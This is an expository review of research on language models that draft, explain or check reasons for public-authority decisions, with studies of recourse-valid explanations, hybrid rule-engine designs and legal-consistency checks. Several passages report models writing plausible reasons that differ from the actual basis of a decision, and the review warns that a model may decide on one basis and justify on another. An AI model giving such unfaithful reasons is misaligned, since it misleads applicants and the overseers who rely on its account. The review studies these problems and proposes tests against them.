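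In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the authority would refuse it again because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing some of the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Let C be the cited facts that the person may change, and let each R be a smallest set of such facts that is enough for a refusal. Then:

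```
the explanation is recourse-valid  ⇔  C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every R
```

If C contains no fact from one of these sets, that set still forces a refusal, whatever the person changes in C. If C contains at least one fact from each set, no set lies wholly outside C, so some change to the facts in C will avoid the refusal. For the childless student who owns a home, a letter that cites only the home fails, and so does one that cites only her studies and the absence of a child. A letter that cites the home and her studies passes, even though it doesn't mention that she has no child.

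In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of refusals with several grounds were cases where citing any one ground alone could not help the applicant. The next table shows how often the models' explanations were recourse-valid. The 11 small models have downloadable weights, and the five leading models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Independent grounds for refusal | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Leading models |
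|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The best models have nearly solved the problem for two or three grounds, but not for four or more. Their success also depends on having the rules, which are not available to a language model that has to explain an opaque score. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B, the best model with downloadable weights, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

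The models did worse at giving concrete advice. Arunkumar V asked 13 models, including two of the leading ones, to write explanations to people who had been refused, then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Many applicants can't change the relevant facts, such as citizenship, and the study didn't measure whether the models tell them so.

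An ordinary check for accuracy misses these failures. When Arunkumar V asked three language models whether the stated reasons were true, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, with little difference between useful and useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model separated the useful explanations from the useless ones almost perfectly.

The duty to give reasons doesn't require advice on how to succeed, so a letter that fails this test isn't necessarily unlawful. An additional experiment tested more directly whether explanations give the actual basis of a decision. It used a system that checks its rules in order and blocks a request under the first one that applies. Five models with downloadable weights gave at least one complete, valid reason in 75% to 99% of their explanations, but gave the reason that had actually blocked the request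 in only 36% to 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that reason in 95%. The weaker models often wrote accurate statements of law and fact that had nothing to do with why the system refused.

Arunkumar V drew the artificial cases from all possible combinations of facts, so the number of refusals with several grounds doesn't show how common such refusals are among real applicants. A language model also identified which facts each explanation cited, though human checks of 200 explanations matched its verdict on 95% of them. The remedy seems to be to give the model a list of every sufficient ground, which justification graphs contain. When three small models received such a list, their explanations were recourse-valid 95% of the time on average.

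### When an official decides and the model drafts

*You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, is optimistic that a language model might help officials draft reasons that are better justified and more intelligible than they could write alone. It also warns that a lazy decision-maker may let the model make the decision.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows how easily that could happen. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a Google system that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if she agrees. The state expects a ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours. A referee could hardly check a ruling against the transcript in five minutes. She would formally be the decision-maker, but the model would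 have supplied both the decision and the reasons.

Her signature could also make mistakes harder to correct, because a Nevada court can't replace the referee's judgement with its own. AI drafts can contain such mistakes. Pasquale mentions two US federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Huq explains that in the UK, meaningful human involvement would also exempt the decision from the special safeguards for automated ones.

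Pasquale finds a possible legal answer in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*. A minister had to consider representations about a site that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that he was "required to apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the representations contained, but he could not simply adopt their assessment. Pasquale argues that this also rules out signing a justification written by a model, however good it is. He wants courts to revive such duties and would exempt only simple cases with low stakes.

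The duty in *Tickner* came from a statute that required the minister to consider the representations, so it doesn't automatically apply to every benefits officer. It is also hard to enforce. Pasquale discusses a proposal to audit officials' thoughtfulness, and repeats its author's concerns that such audits cost money and that rubber-stamping is hard to define or prove. The pressure to save time is also growing. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. She also mentions a worry that students who rely on AI won't develop research and critical thinking skills, and the same could happen to caseworkers.

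Even a conscientious official can sign a letter that gives reasons she did not rely on. Suppose she refuses compensation because she thinks a child's illness is not serious, and asks a model to write the letter. The model adds that care at home is not the most expedient arrangement, which is a separate ground under the Danish statute. She reads this, finds it sensible and signs. The letter now gives two grounds for a decision she based on one, so the refusal looks better supported than it was. An authority could largely prevent this by having officials record the outcome and their grounds before they see a draft. A court could then compare the record with the letter.

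### The administrative Turing test

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) are much less worried about how a draft is produced. They argue that the law never requires an authority to describe the activity in a caseworker's brain, and that a description of an algorithm's calculations would be just as little help to a parent refused compensation, who needs a legal justification. They compare the official to a translator revising a draft from Google Translate, where only the quality of the final translation matters.

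To protect that quality, they propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. For perhaps 10% of cases, a caseworker and an algorithm would each draft a decision. A second caseworker would finalise the decision using the more convincing draft, without knowing which was which, and the algorithm would learn from the result. In a related proposal, people would draft about 20% of cases from scratch. This would keep the algorithm from learning only from its own drafts and allow officials to keep adapting their practice to new circumstances.

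One advantage of the test is that a caseworker with two conflicting drafts has to think about the case. Another is that the authority can look for systematic differences between human and machine drafts. In response to the fear of rubber-stamping, Olsen and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if the machine's drafts are legally worse than those people would have written, and the test would help to detect that.

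But the test measures how convincing a draft is. Both loan explanations about debt might pass, because the caseworker sees only one version of the file. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may pick up legally invalid features such as gender, or even a characteristic use of punctuation. Training the model on the preferred drafts could also make it more persuasive without making it more honest.

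The comparison with translation also fails here. A reader can check a translation against the original, regardless of who or what produced it, but reasons for a decision include a claim about how the decision came about. If the second caseworker really adopts a draft after considering the file, the claim is true and the draft's origin doesn't matter. In the cases with only one draft, nothing in the test ensures that she does. An authority could improve the test by adding pairs of fictional files that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as religion, and checking whether the drafts reach different outcomes.

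### Officials rationalise too

Olsen and colleagues see an irony in demanding transparency from an artificial neural network but not from the brain. The experiment with federal judges supports them. Sympathy had a large effect on these experienced judges, but none of them mentioned it. If the law accepts their reasons, it may seem unfair to reject a model's reasons because an unstated factor might have influenced the model.

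This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete account of a model's internal workings before an authority may use it, but a poor defence of inaccurate reasons. The law doesn't permit a judge to convict someone for being unlikeable and then cite the statute, even if weak enforcement means she often isn't caught. Posner and Saran also warn that an AI that matched human judges perfectly would decide on one basis and write its reasons on another, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that. A model trained on an authority's old files might learn to do the same.

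Thirty-one judges have different sympathies, and an appeal goes to someone else. But if one model drafts every refusal in a country, everyone faces the same hidden bias, and an appeal offers little protection when the appeal body uses the same model.

However, a model is much easier to test than a human official. Nobody can ask a caseworker to decide 2,500 applications twice, with one sentence changed and no memory of the first time. An authority can run this test on a model before using it and again after every update. It therefore has less excuse than an employer of human officials for not knowing what influences its decisions. If an applicant suspects that her religion counted against her, the authority can also run her file with and without that fact, many times each because a model's answer can vary by chance. A clear difference in the results would be strong evidence that the letter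 had left out part of the actual basis for the refusal.

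## Putting learned models and explicit rules together

A rule-based system can cite the legal ground for a decision, but it can't read a doctor's letter or an applicant's account of her situation. A language model can read both, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that led to its answer. Several research groups have therefore combined the two. Whether the combination produces adequate reasons depends on which part of the decision each system handles.

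| Design | What enters | What comes out | Which part has reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model handles the conversation and rules decide | The applicant's own words | A decision under the encoded rules | Everything after the model has turned her words into facts |
| A language model encodes the law and a solver checks explanations | The statute, a decision letter and the facts of the case | A verdict on whether the letter conflicts with the statute | The verdict, which names the provisions involved |
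| A program learns rules from past judgments | Encoded law and decided cases | New rules, and possible outcomes for new cases | The steps that rest on the statute |
| A learned model supplies one fact | Records about the applicant, such as a medical file | An open fact for a justification graph | Everything above that fact |

### A chatbot controlled by rules

Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, describe a Danish chatbot that lets citizens answer official questions in their own words. Its rules form a Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph. The nodes are activities, such as answering a question or setting a deadline, and the arrows determine which activities must come first, which become obligatory and which are excluded. A rule engine tracks what has happened and what still has to happen.

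A conversation runs as follows:

1. The engine picks the next question, preferably one that the rules both allow and require at that point.
2. The citizen chooses one of the offered answers or writes her own.
3. If she writes her own, the language model receives her text, the question and all other open questions with their permitted answers. It returns a permitted answer, and sometimes answers to other questions that her text also seems to settle.
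4. The program checks that each answer has the right form, for instance that a date is a date. It asks the citizen to confirm any answers to other questions.
5. The engine records the answer and works out what to ask next. When no required activity remains, it returns its conclusion.

The prototype covers an 11-page guideline for people who had been in contact with someone infected with Covid-19. When the chatbot asks a citizen whether she lives with the infected person, she can type "No way, it is my neighbor", and the chatbot records "No". It shows the recorded answer under her message, with a pencil icon for correcting it.

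The language model can't skip a required question or reach a conclusion that the rules don't allow. But if a citizen writes that she stays with the infected person at weekends and the model records "No", the engine accepts the answer because it has the right form. Chalkidis and colleagues consider this kind of misreading the main remaining risk. The language component returns no confidence score, so the program can't hold back doubtful readings. The citizen has to confirm the extra answers, but the model's reading of her direct answer counts unless she notices the mistake. It would be safer to show her every fact the conclusion depends on before the decision becomes final. A justification graph would identify those facts.

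Chalkidis and colleagues report no measured accuracy, although their title uses the word "accurate". They plan to test the chatbot on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed, checking both the legal outcome and how it interprets the citizen's words. They also plan to add functions that explain how the engine reached a result or why it doesn't allow an activity.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested older models, gives some support to this division of labour. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal items such as dates and parties, but accuracy on legal reasoning, averaged across the tested models, was below 40%. However, newer models are much better at legal reasoning, and small reading errors add up. If a decision needs 20 facts and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be right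 in only 54% of cases.

The Danish team is also encoding a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. The agency may ask a student for more medical information but must then set a deadline. If she neither replies nor asks for an extension, the agency decides using the information it has, and often refuses the grant. A DCR graph can represent the duty to set a deadline separately from whether the agency has set one, which the ordinary rules of a justification graph can't do. A refusal letter based on the DCR graph could therefore set out the request, the deadline and the missing reply. But Chalkidis and colleagues warn that DCR graphs become hard to understand with more than 20 to 30 activities.

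### Why the model doesn't apply the rules itself

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) argue against letting a language model decide cases just because it can read the statute. They work for Aethis, whose system uses language models to write eligibility rules and a solver to apply them. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together.

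Simpson and colleagues tested language models on nested exceptions, where a condition applies unless an exemption does, unless something else overrides the exemption. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. They ran each of the other seven cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. In every error, the model rejected someone who qualified. A prompt designed to fix the problem cut these wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

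By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same and nobody had announced a new version. An authority that had tested the model in March would no longer have known how it behaved, and a later change could just as easily make it less accurate.

The company's solver gave the expected answer in all 225 of its test scenarios, but this shows little because the expected answers came from the same formal rules. In a better test, the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from nine legal tasks written by other researchers. Newer models may have closed this gap. Even so, a solver's answer follows from rules that a lawyer can read and an authority can keep on file, and the answer stays the same until somebody changes the rules.

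Simpson and colleagues say their design moves uncertainty from the individual decision to the writing of the rules, where people can review it. That review matters a great deal because an encoding error affects everyone the rule covers, as it did in Robodebt.

### Checking benefit letters against the law

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses a language model and a solver to check explanations that an authority has already given. Its case study is CalFresh, California's version of the US food assistance programme SNAP, in which counties must send a notice explaining each approval, refusal, reduction or termination.

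OpenAI's o1 model translated the provisions of the state's CalFresh manual into logical rules, each stored with its citation. It also translated the explanations in the notices into logical form. The solver then tested whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, the solver returned a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

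In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a one-person household. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation unchanged, the solver reported a conflict and named the income provision.

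The study used 50 decisions from appeal hearings, ten on each of five topics. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reconstructed the notices and facts from these decisions because they didn't have the original files. They made 50 faulty examples by reversing the outcome in each case. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for how well the solver found the right provision in the faulty examples. The score is 1 if the solver finds every correct provision and no others.

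| Topic | Correct verdicts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The reported overall accuracy is 97.7%. The income score is about what the solver would get if it named three provisions each time and only one was right. An appeal lawyer could work with that, but a claimant would have trouble knowing which provision to dispute.

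A reversed outcome is also unusually easy to find. Hardly any county would write that someone earns too much and is therefore eligible, but a county might well apply the wrong income limit. The hearing decision in the San Diego case mentions two limits, $1,354 in general and $2,082 for households with a special status. For someone with an income of $1,700, the result could depend on which one applies. The check treated the limit as one of the facts of the case, so if the county had chosen the wrong limit, the solver might have accepted it.

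The San Diego explanation passed even though the sentence quoted from the notice contains no figures. The solver got the figures from the hearing record. At the hearing, the man said someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count. A notice that listed the benefits as income would have shown him where he and the county disagreed.

There is a logical weakness as well. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla test whether the explanation is consistent with the law, which is less than showing that the law supports the decision. If T is the encoded law, F the facts and d the decision, the two tests are:

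```
consistent:  T, F and d can all be true together
supported:   T, F and ∼d cannot all be true together
```

Suppose T contains only the rule that income above the limit makes a person ineligible. A county ends someone's benefits because she moved house, although her income is below the limit. The decision is consistent with T, since the rule covers only higher incomes, but T doesn't support it, because she could equally well be eligible. Checking consistency would catch the mistake if T also contained the conditions for eligibility and the file contained all the facts. It would be more reliable to also test whether T supports the decision, which the same solver could do. A true justification graph passes this second test automatically.

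Using o1 to translate both the law and the letters creates another risk. If it misreads a term in the same way both times, the solver will find that the two agree.

An authority could also run a check before it sends the letter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) considers a system in which a language model compares a caseworker's preliminary decision with the documents and flags possible errors for a reviewer. The simulation assumes the model can detect data-entry mistakes but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. It also assumes reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. The researchers generated the flags by altering records of known errors, so the study estimates what such a system could achieve but does not test an actual model.

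### A lawful explanation that isn't the real one

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their check to work whether a caseworker, a rule-based program or a learned model made the decision. This makes it widely usable, but also means it can't establish the actual basis of a decision.

Suppose a learned model rejects a claim because the applicant recently moved. Someone drafting the letter then notices that her income is above the limit and gives that as the reason. The letter passes both logical tests, since the income figure is correct and the provision requires a refusal, but it misstates why the authority refused her claim.

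If a letter says a claim was rejected because the applicant's income was too high, the authority can check whether that was the actual basis. It can compare the letter with a rule-based system's record of the rules it applied, or rerun a learned model on the same file with a lower income. If the model still rejects the claim, income probably wasn't the basis, unless another ground was also enough for a rejection.

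A letter can fail the legal check but pass this one if it honestly gives an unlawful ground, such as "We refused your claim because you moved." That is arguably better for the applicant than a lawful reason that isn't the real one, because she can use the unlawful ground to win an appeal.

### Rules learned from judgments

Instead of encoding a statute, a program can learn rules from the way courts have applied it. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, do this for parts of the Italian Criminal Code. They encoded articles on offences such as theft, robbery and assault by hand, because they consider the text of the law fixed. They then gave decided cases to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Its task is:

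```
given   encoded law B, candidate rules S and decided cases E
find    a small set H ⊆ S such that B and H together give the results in E
```

From a judgment about a slap, for example, it learned this rule:

```
damage(offender, victim) ← slap(offender, victim), offender ≠ victim
```

The system can display the steps behind a conclusion as indented text or as a graph. In one example, it concludes that Carlo injured Beatrice because he caused her a skin lesion, which counts as an illness, and intended to harm her.

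Dovier and colleagues used about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. The number of candidate rules ranged from 11 to 93,996. Learning took 0.2 seconds with the 11 candidates for theft and robbery, which people had written, and more than nine minutes with the longest list, which the program had generated. For some groups of articles, this method would have run out of memory. The published results include running times but not how often the learned rules predict judgments the system hasn't seen.

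Choosing from 11 rules written by people is a limited form of learning. The developers decide which interpretations to consider, and the program finds the ones that fit the cases. This makes absurd rules less likely, but the program can't find an interpretation that the developers didn't think of.

A learned rule isn't a legal ground merely because it fits the judgments. In Italy, past judgments can guide a court but don't become part of the code, so Dovier and colleagues' system adds a marker, "using_judgment", whenever a conclusion depends on a learned rule. Readers can then see which steps of the explanation come from the articles of the code and which from earlier cases.

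The marker doesn't show whether the learned rule is a good interpretation. If a court reasoned that a slap counts as an assault under a particular article, the article is the legal ground, and the court's argument helps to establish what the article means. ILASP receives the facts and the result without that argument. If every slap in the examples was deliberate, there is no basis in the examples for including intent as a condition. The learned rule above doesn't mention intent, so another rule would have to add that condition.

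A program that learns from outcomes can also pick up patterns that judges would never defend. The 31 US federal judges in the experiment described earlier were far more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant. If someone encoded remorse as a fact and supplied suitable candidate rules, a program could learn a rule that convicts unrepentant defendants. The rule would describe the judges' behaviour accurately but have no basis in law. Binding precedent wouldn't change this, because later courts follow the legal reasoning in earlier decisions, not every pattern in their outcomes.

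An administrative authority could still use learned rules to discover its own habits. If a program found that officials always accept a particular medical certificate, lawyers could check the practice against the statute and the authority could publish it as a guideline. Decision letters could then cite both, and an applicant could object if an official departed from the guideline in her case.

Earlier judgments can also conflict. In 2022 a court in Bari held that neck pain is only pain, whereas Italy's Court of Cassation had treated it as an illness in 2008. The classification determines whether an attacker caused personal injury. One principle favours the later ruling, and another favours the higher court's. The system reports the contradiction and leaves it to a person to resolve, which is better than choosing the more common answer without mentioning the conflict.

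### A model's finding as an open fact

An authority could write all the rules explicitly and use a learned model for just one fact that is hard to establish. Suppose a resident with a severe disability is entitled to a supplement:

```
supplement  ← resident, severeDisability
∼supplement ← ∼resident
∼supplement ← ∼severeDisability
```

A model reads an applicant's medical file and puts the probability that her disability is severe at 38%. The program treats anything below 50% as "not severe", so the authority refuses the supplement. This is the whole graph:

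```
∼supplement → ∼severeDisability
```

The graph is complete, because every path may end in an open fact and severity is one. The authority can cite the provision and show that it requires a refusal. But the applicant wants to know why her disability isn't severe, and the graph contains nothing about that. It would look the same if the probability had been 2%. The Danish chatbot has the same gap on a smaller scale when it turns a sentence into "No", though the citizen can see and correct the error.

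The authority could narrow the gap by using the value "unknown". It might treat the disability as severe when the model's probability is above 90%, as not severe when it is below 10%, and as unknown in between. At 38%, neither the award nor the refusal would have enough support, and an official would have to examine the case. This works only if the probabilities are reliable, and a refusal at 2% would still lack reasons for the finding that the disability is not severe.

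It would be better to give the model a narrower question. If the statute defined a severe disability as needing help every day or being unable to walk 50 metres, the encoder could write those conditions as rules. The model would only have to find the walking distance in the medical report and mark the passage, so that the applicant could check the figure. If the statute leaves "severe" undefined, somebody has to judge whether her condition qualifies, and the authority needs that person's reasons.

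Authorities already rely on doctors for facts like this, and a graph that ends in a doctor's finding looks the same as one that ends in a model's. The important difference is in what supports the finding. A proper medical report describes the examination and explains why the results do or don't amount to a severe disability. The applicant's own doctor can reply to it, and a court can question the expert. Górski says that courts can't just report an expert's conclusion, and the same applies to authorities.

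Some doctors' reports give no more explanation than a score. If a doctor writes only "not severe", the authority should ask for an explanation before relying on that finding, and the doctor can provide one. A language model can also write a plausible medical explanation on request, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its finding.

A model's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's, but an applicant can't tell from a 5% error rate whether the model is wrong about her. A sensible compromise would be to use the model's finding to speed up awards and send every likely refusal to a doctor, much as Pasquale and Malgieri suggest for disability claims in the United States.

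### Linking each claim to evidence

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a way to control which statements by a language model enter the official record. The model drafts an argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. A separate program with fixed rules accepts the draft only if it meets five conditions:

1. Every claim has a link to at least one piece of evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a human to approve.
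2. The evidence comes from an authorised source.
3. All required steps are present, such as checking each eligibility condition.
4. No claims directly contradict each other, unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
5. Each part written by AI has a record of the model version, the prompt, the documents it received and any human edits.

In the disability case, the claim "not severe" would need either a link to the medical file or a person's approval. A reviewer could follow the link and read the passage, which is better than seeing only the 38% figure.

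But the first condition requires only that a link exists. The draft could claim that the disability isn't severe, cite a doctor's letter that describes it as severe, and still meet all five conditions. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking claims to sources doesn't guarantee that the claims are correct. A person or another program would have to compare each claim with the passage it cites.

If a draft fails, the system can retrieve more evidence and try again until one passes. This helps when the model has left out a required step, but it also lets the model keep searching for support for a conclusion that it or an official has already reached. The published algorithm saves the argument and its history only after a draft passes. An authority that wants to show the actual basis of its decision should also keep the rejected drafts.

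Nobody has yet evaluated the proposal in use. Moghaddam supports it with worked examples and with properties that follow from the design. For example, a claim without a link or a label can't enter the record. A useful evaluation would measure how many wrong claims enter with a link, and whether busy officials read the assumptions before approving them.

### Public authorities

The Dutch interior ministry is building a system called regelrecht that runs encoded legislation. According to the project's page on code.overheid.nl, the government's code platform, the engine returns every result with a full explanation trail. A separate collection holds about 22,000 files of Dutch law. Some of its branches contain the output of "enrichment runs" and are named after AI tools, including Claude. Language models therefore seem to help encode the law, and a rule engine applies it, as in the Aethis system.

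The ministry tests its encodings on example cases, many of them from the explanatory memoranda that accompany Dutch bills. Passing these tests is good evidence that an encoding matches what the legislature meant. On 3 December 2026 the developers changed how the engine handles provisions that override other laws, so that it uses the version in force on the relevant date. This should help prevent a letter from citing a rule that didn't yet apply. The applications on the page are demonstrations and proofs of concept, for example on repayment schemes.

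Danish authorities already use DCR graphs in case-management systems, but the chatbot is still a prototype. Copenhagen University's project page, *XHAILe*, lists the association of Danish municipalities as a partner and includes staff from Copenhagen, Aarhus, Odense and Gentofte. The researchers have yet to evaluate the system on cases from local and central government.

Aethis is running a pilot in UK immigration law, but its users are solicitors, not the authority that decides. The system assesses whether a client qualifies, and the solicitor reviews the assessment. The CalFresh checker isn't part of any county's procedure either. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest that both agencies and claimants' lawyers could use it. Use by lawyers wouldn't require the county to change how it makes decisions.
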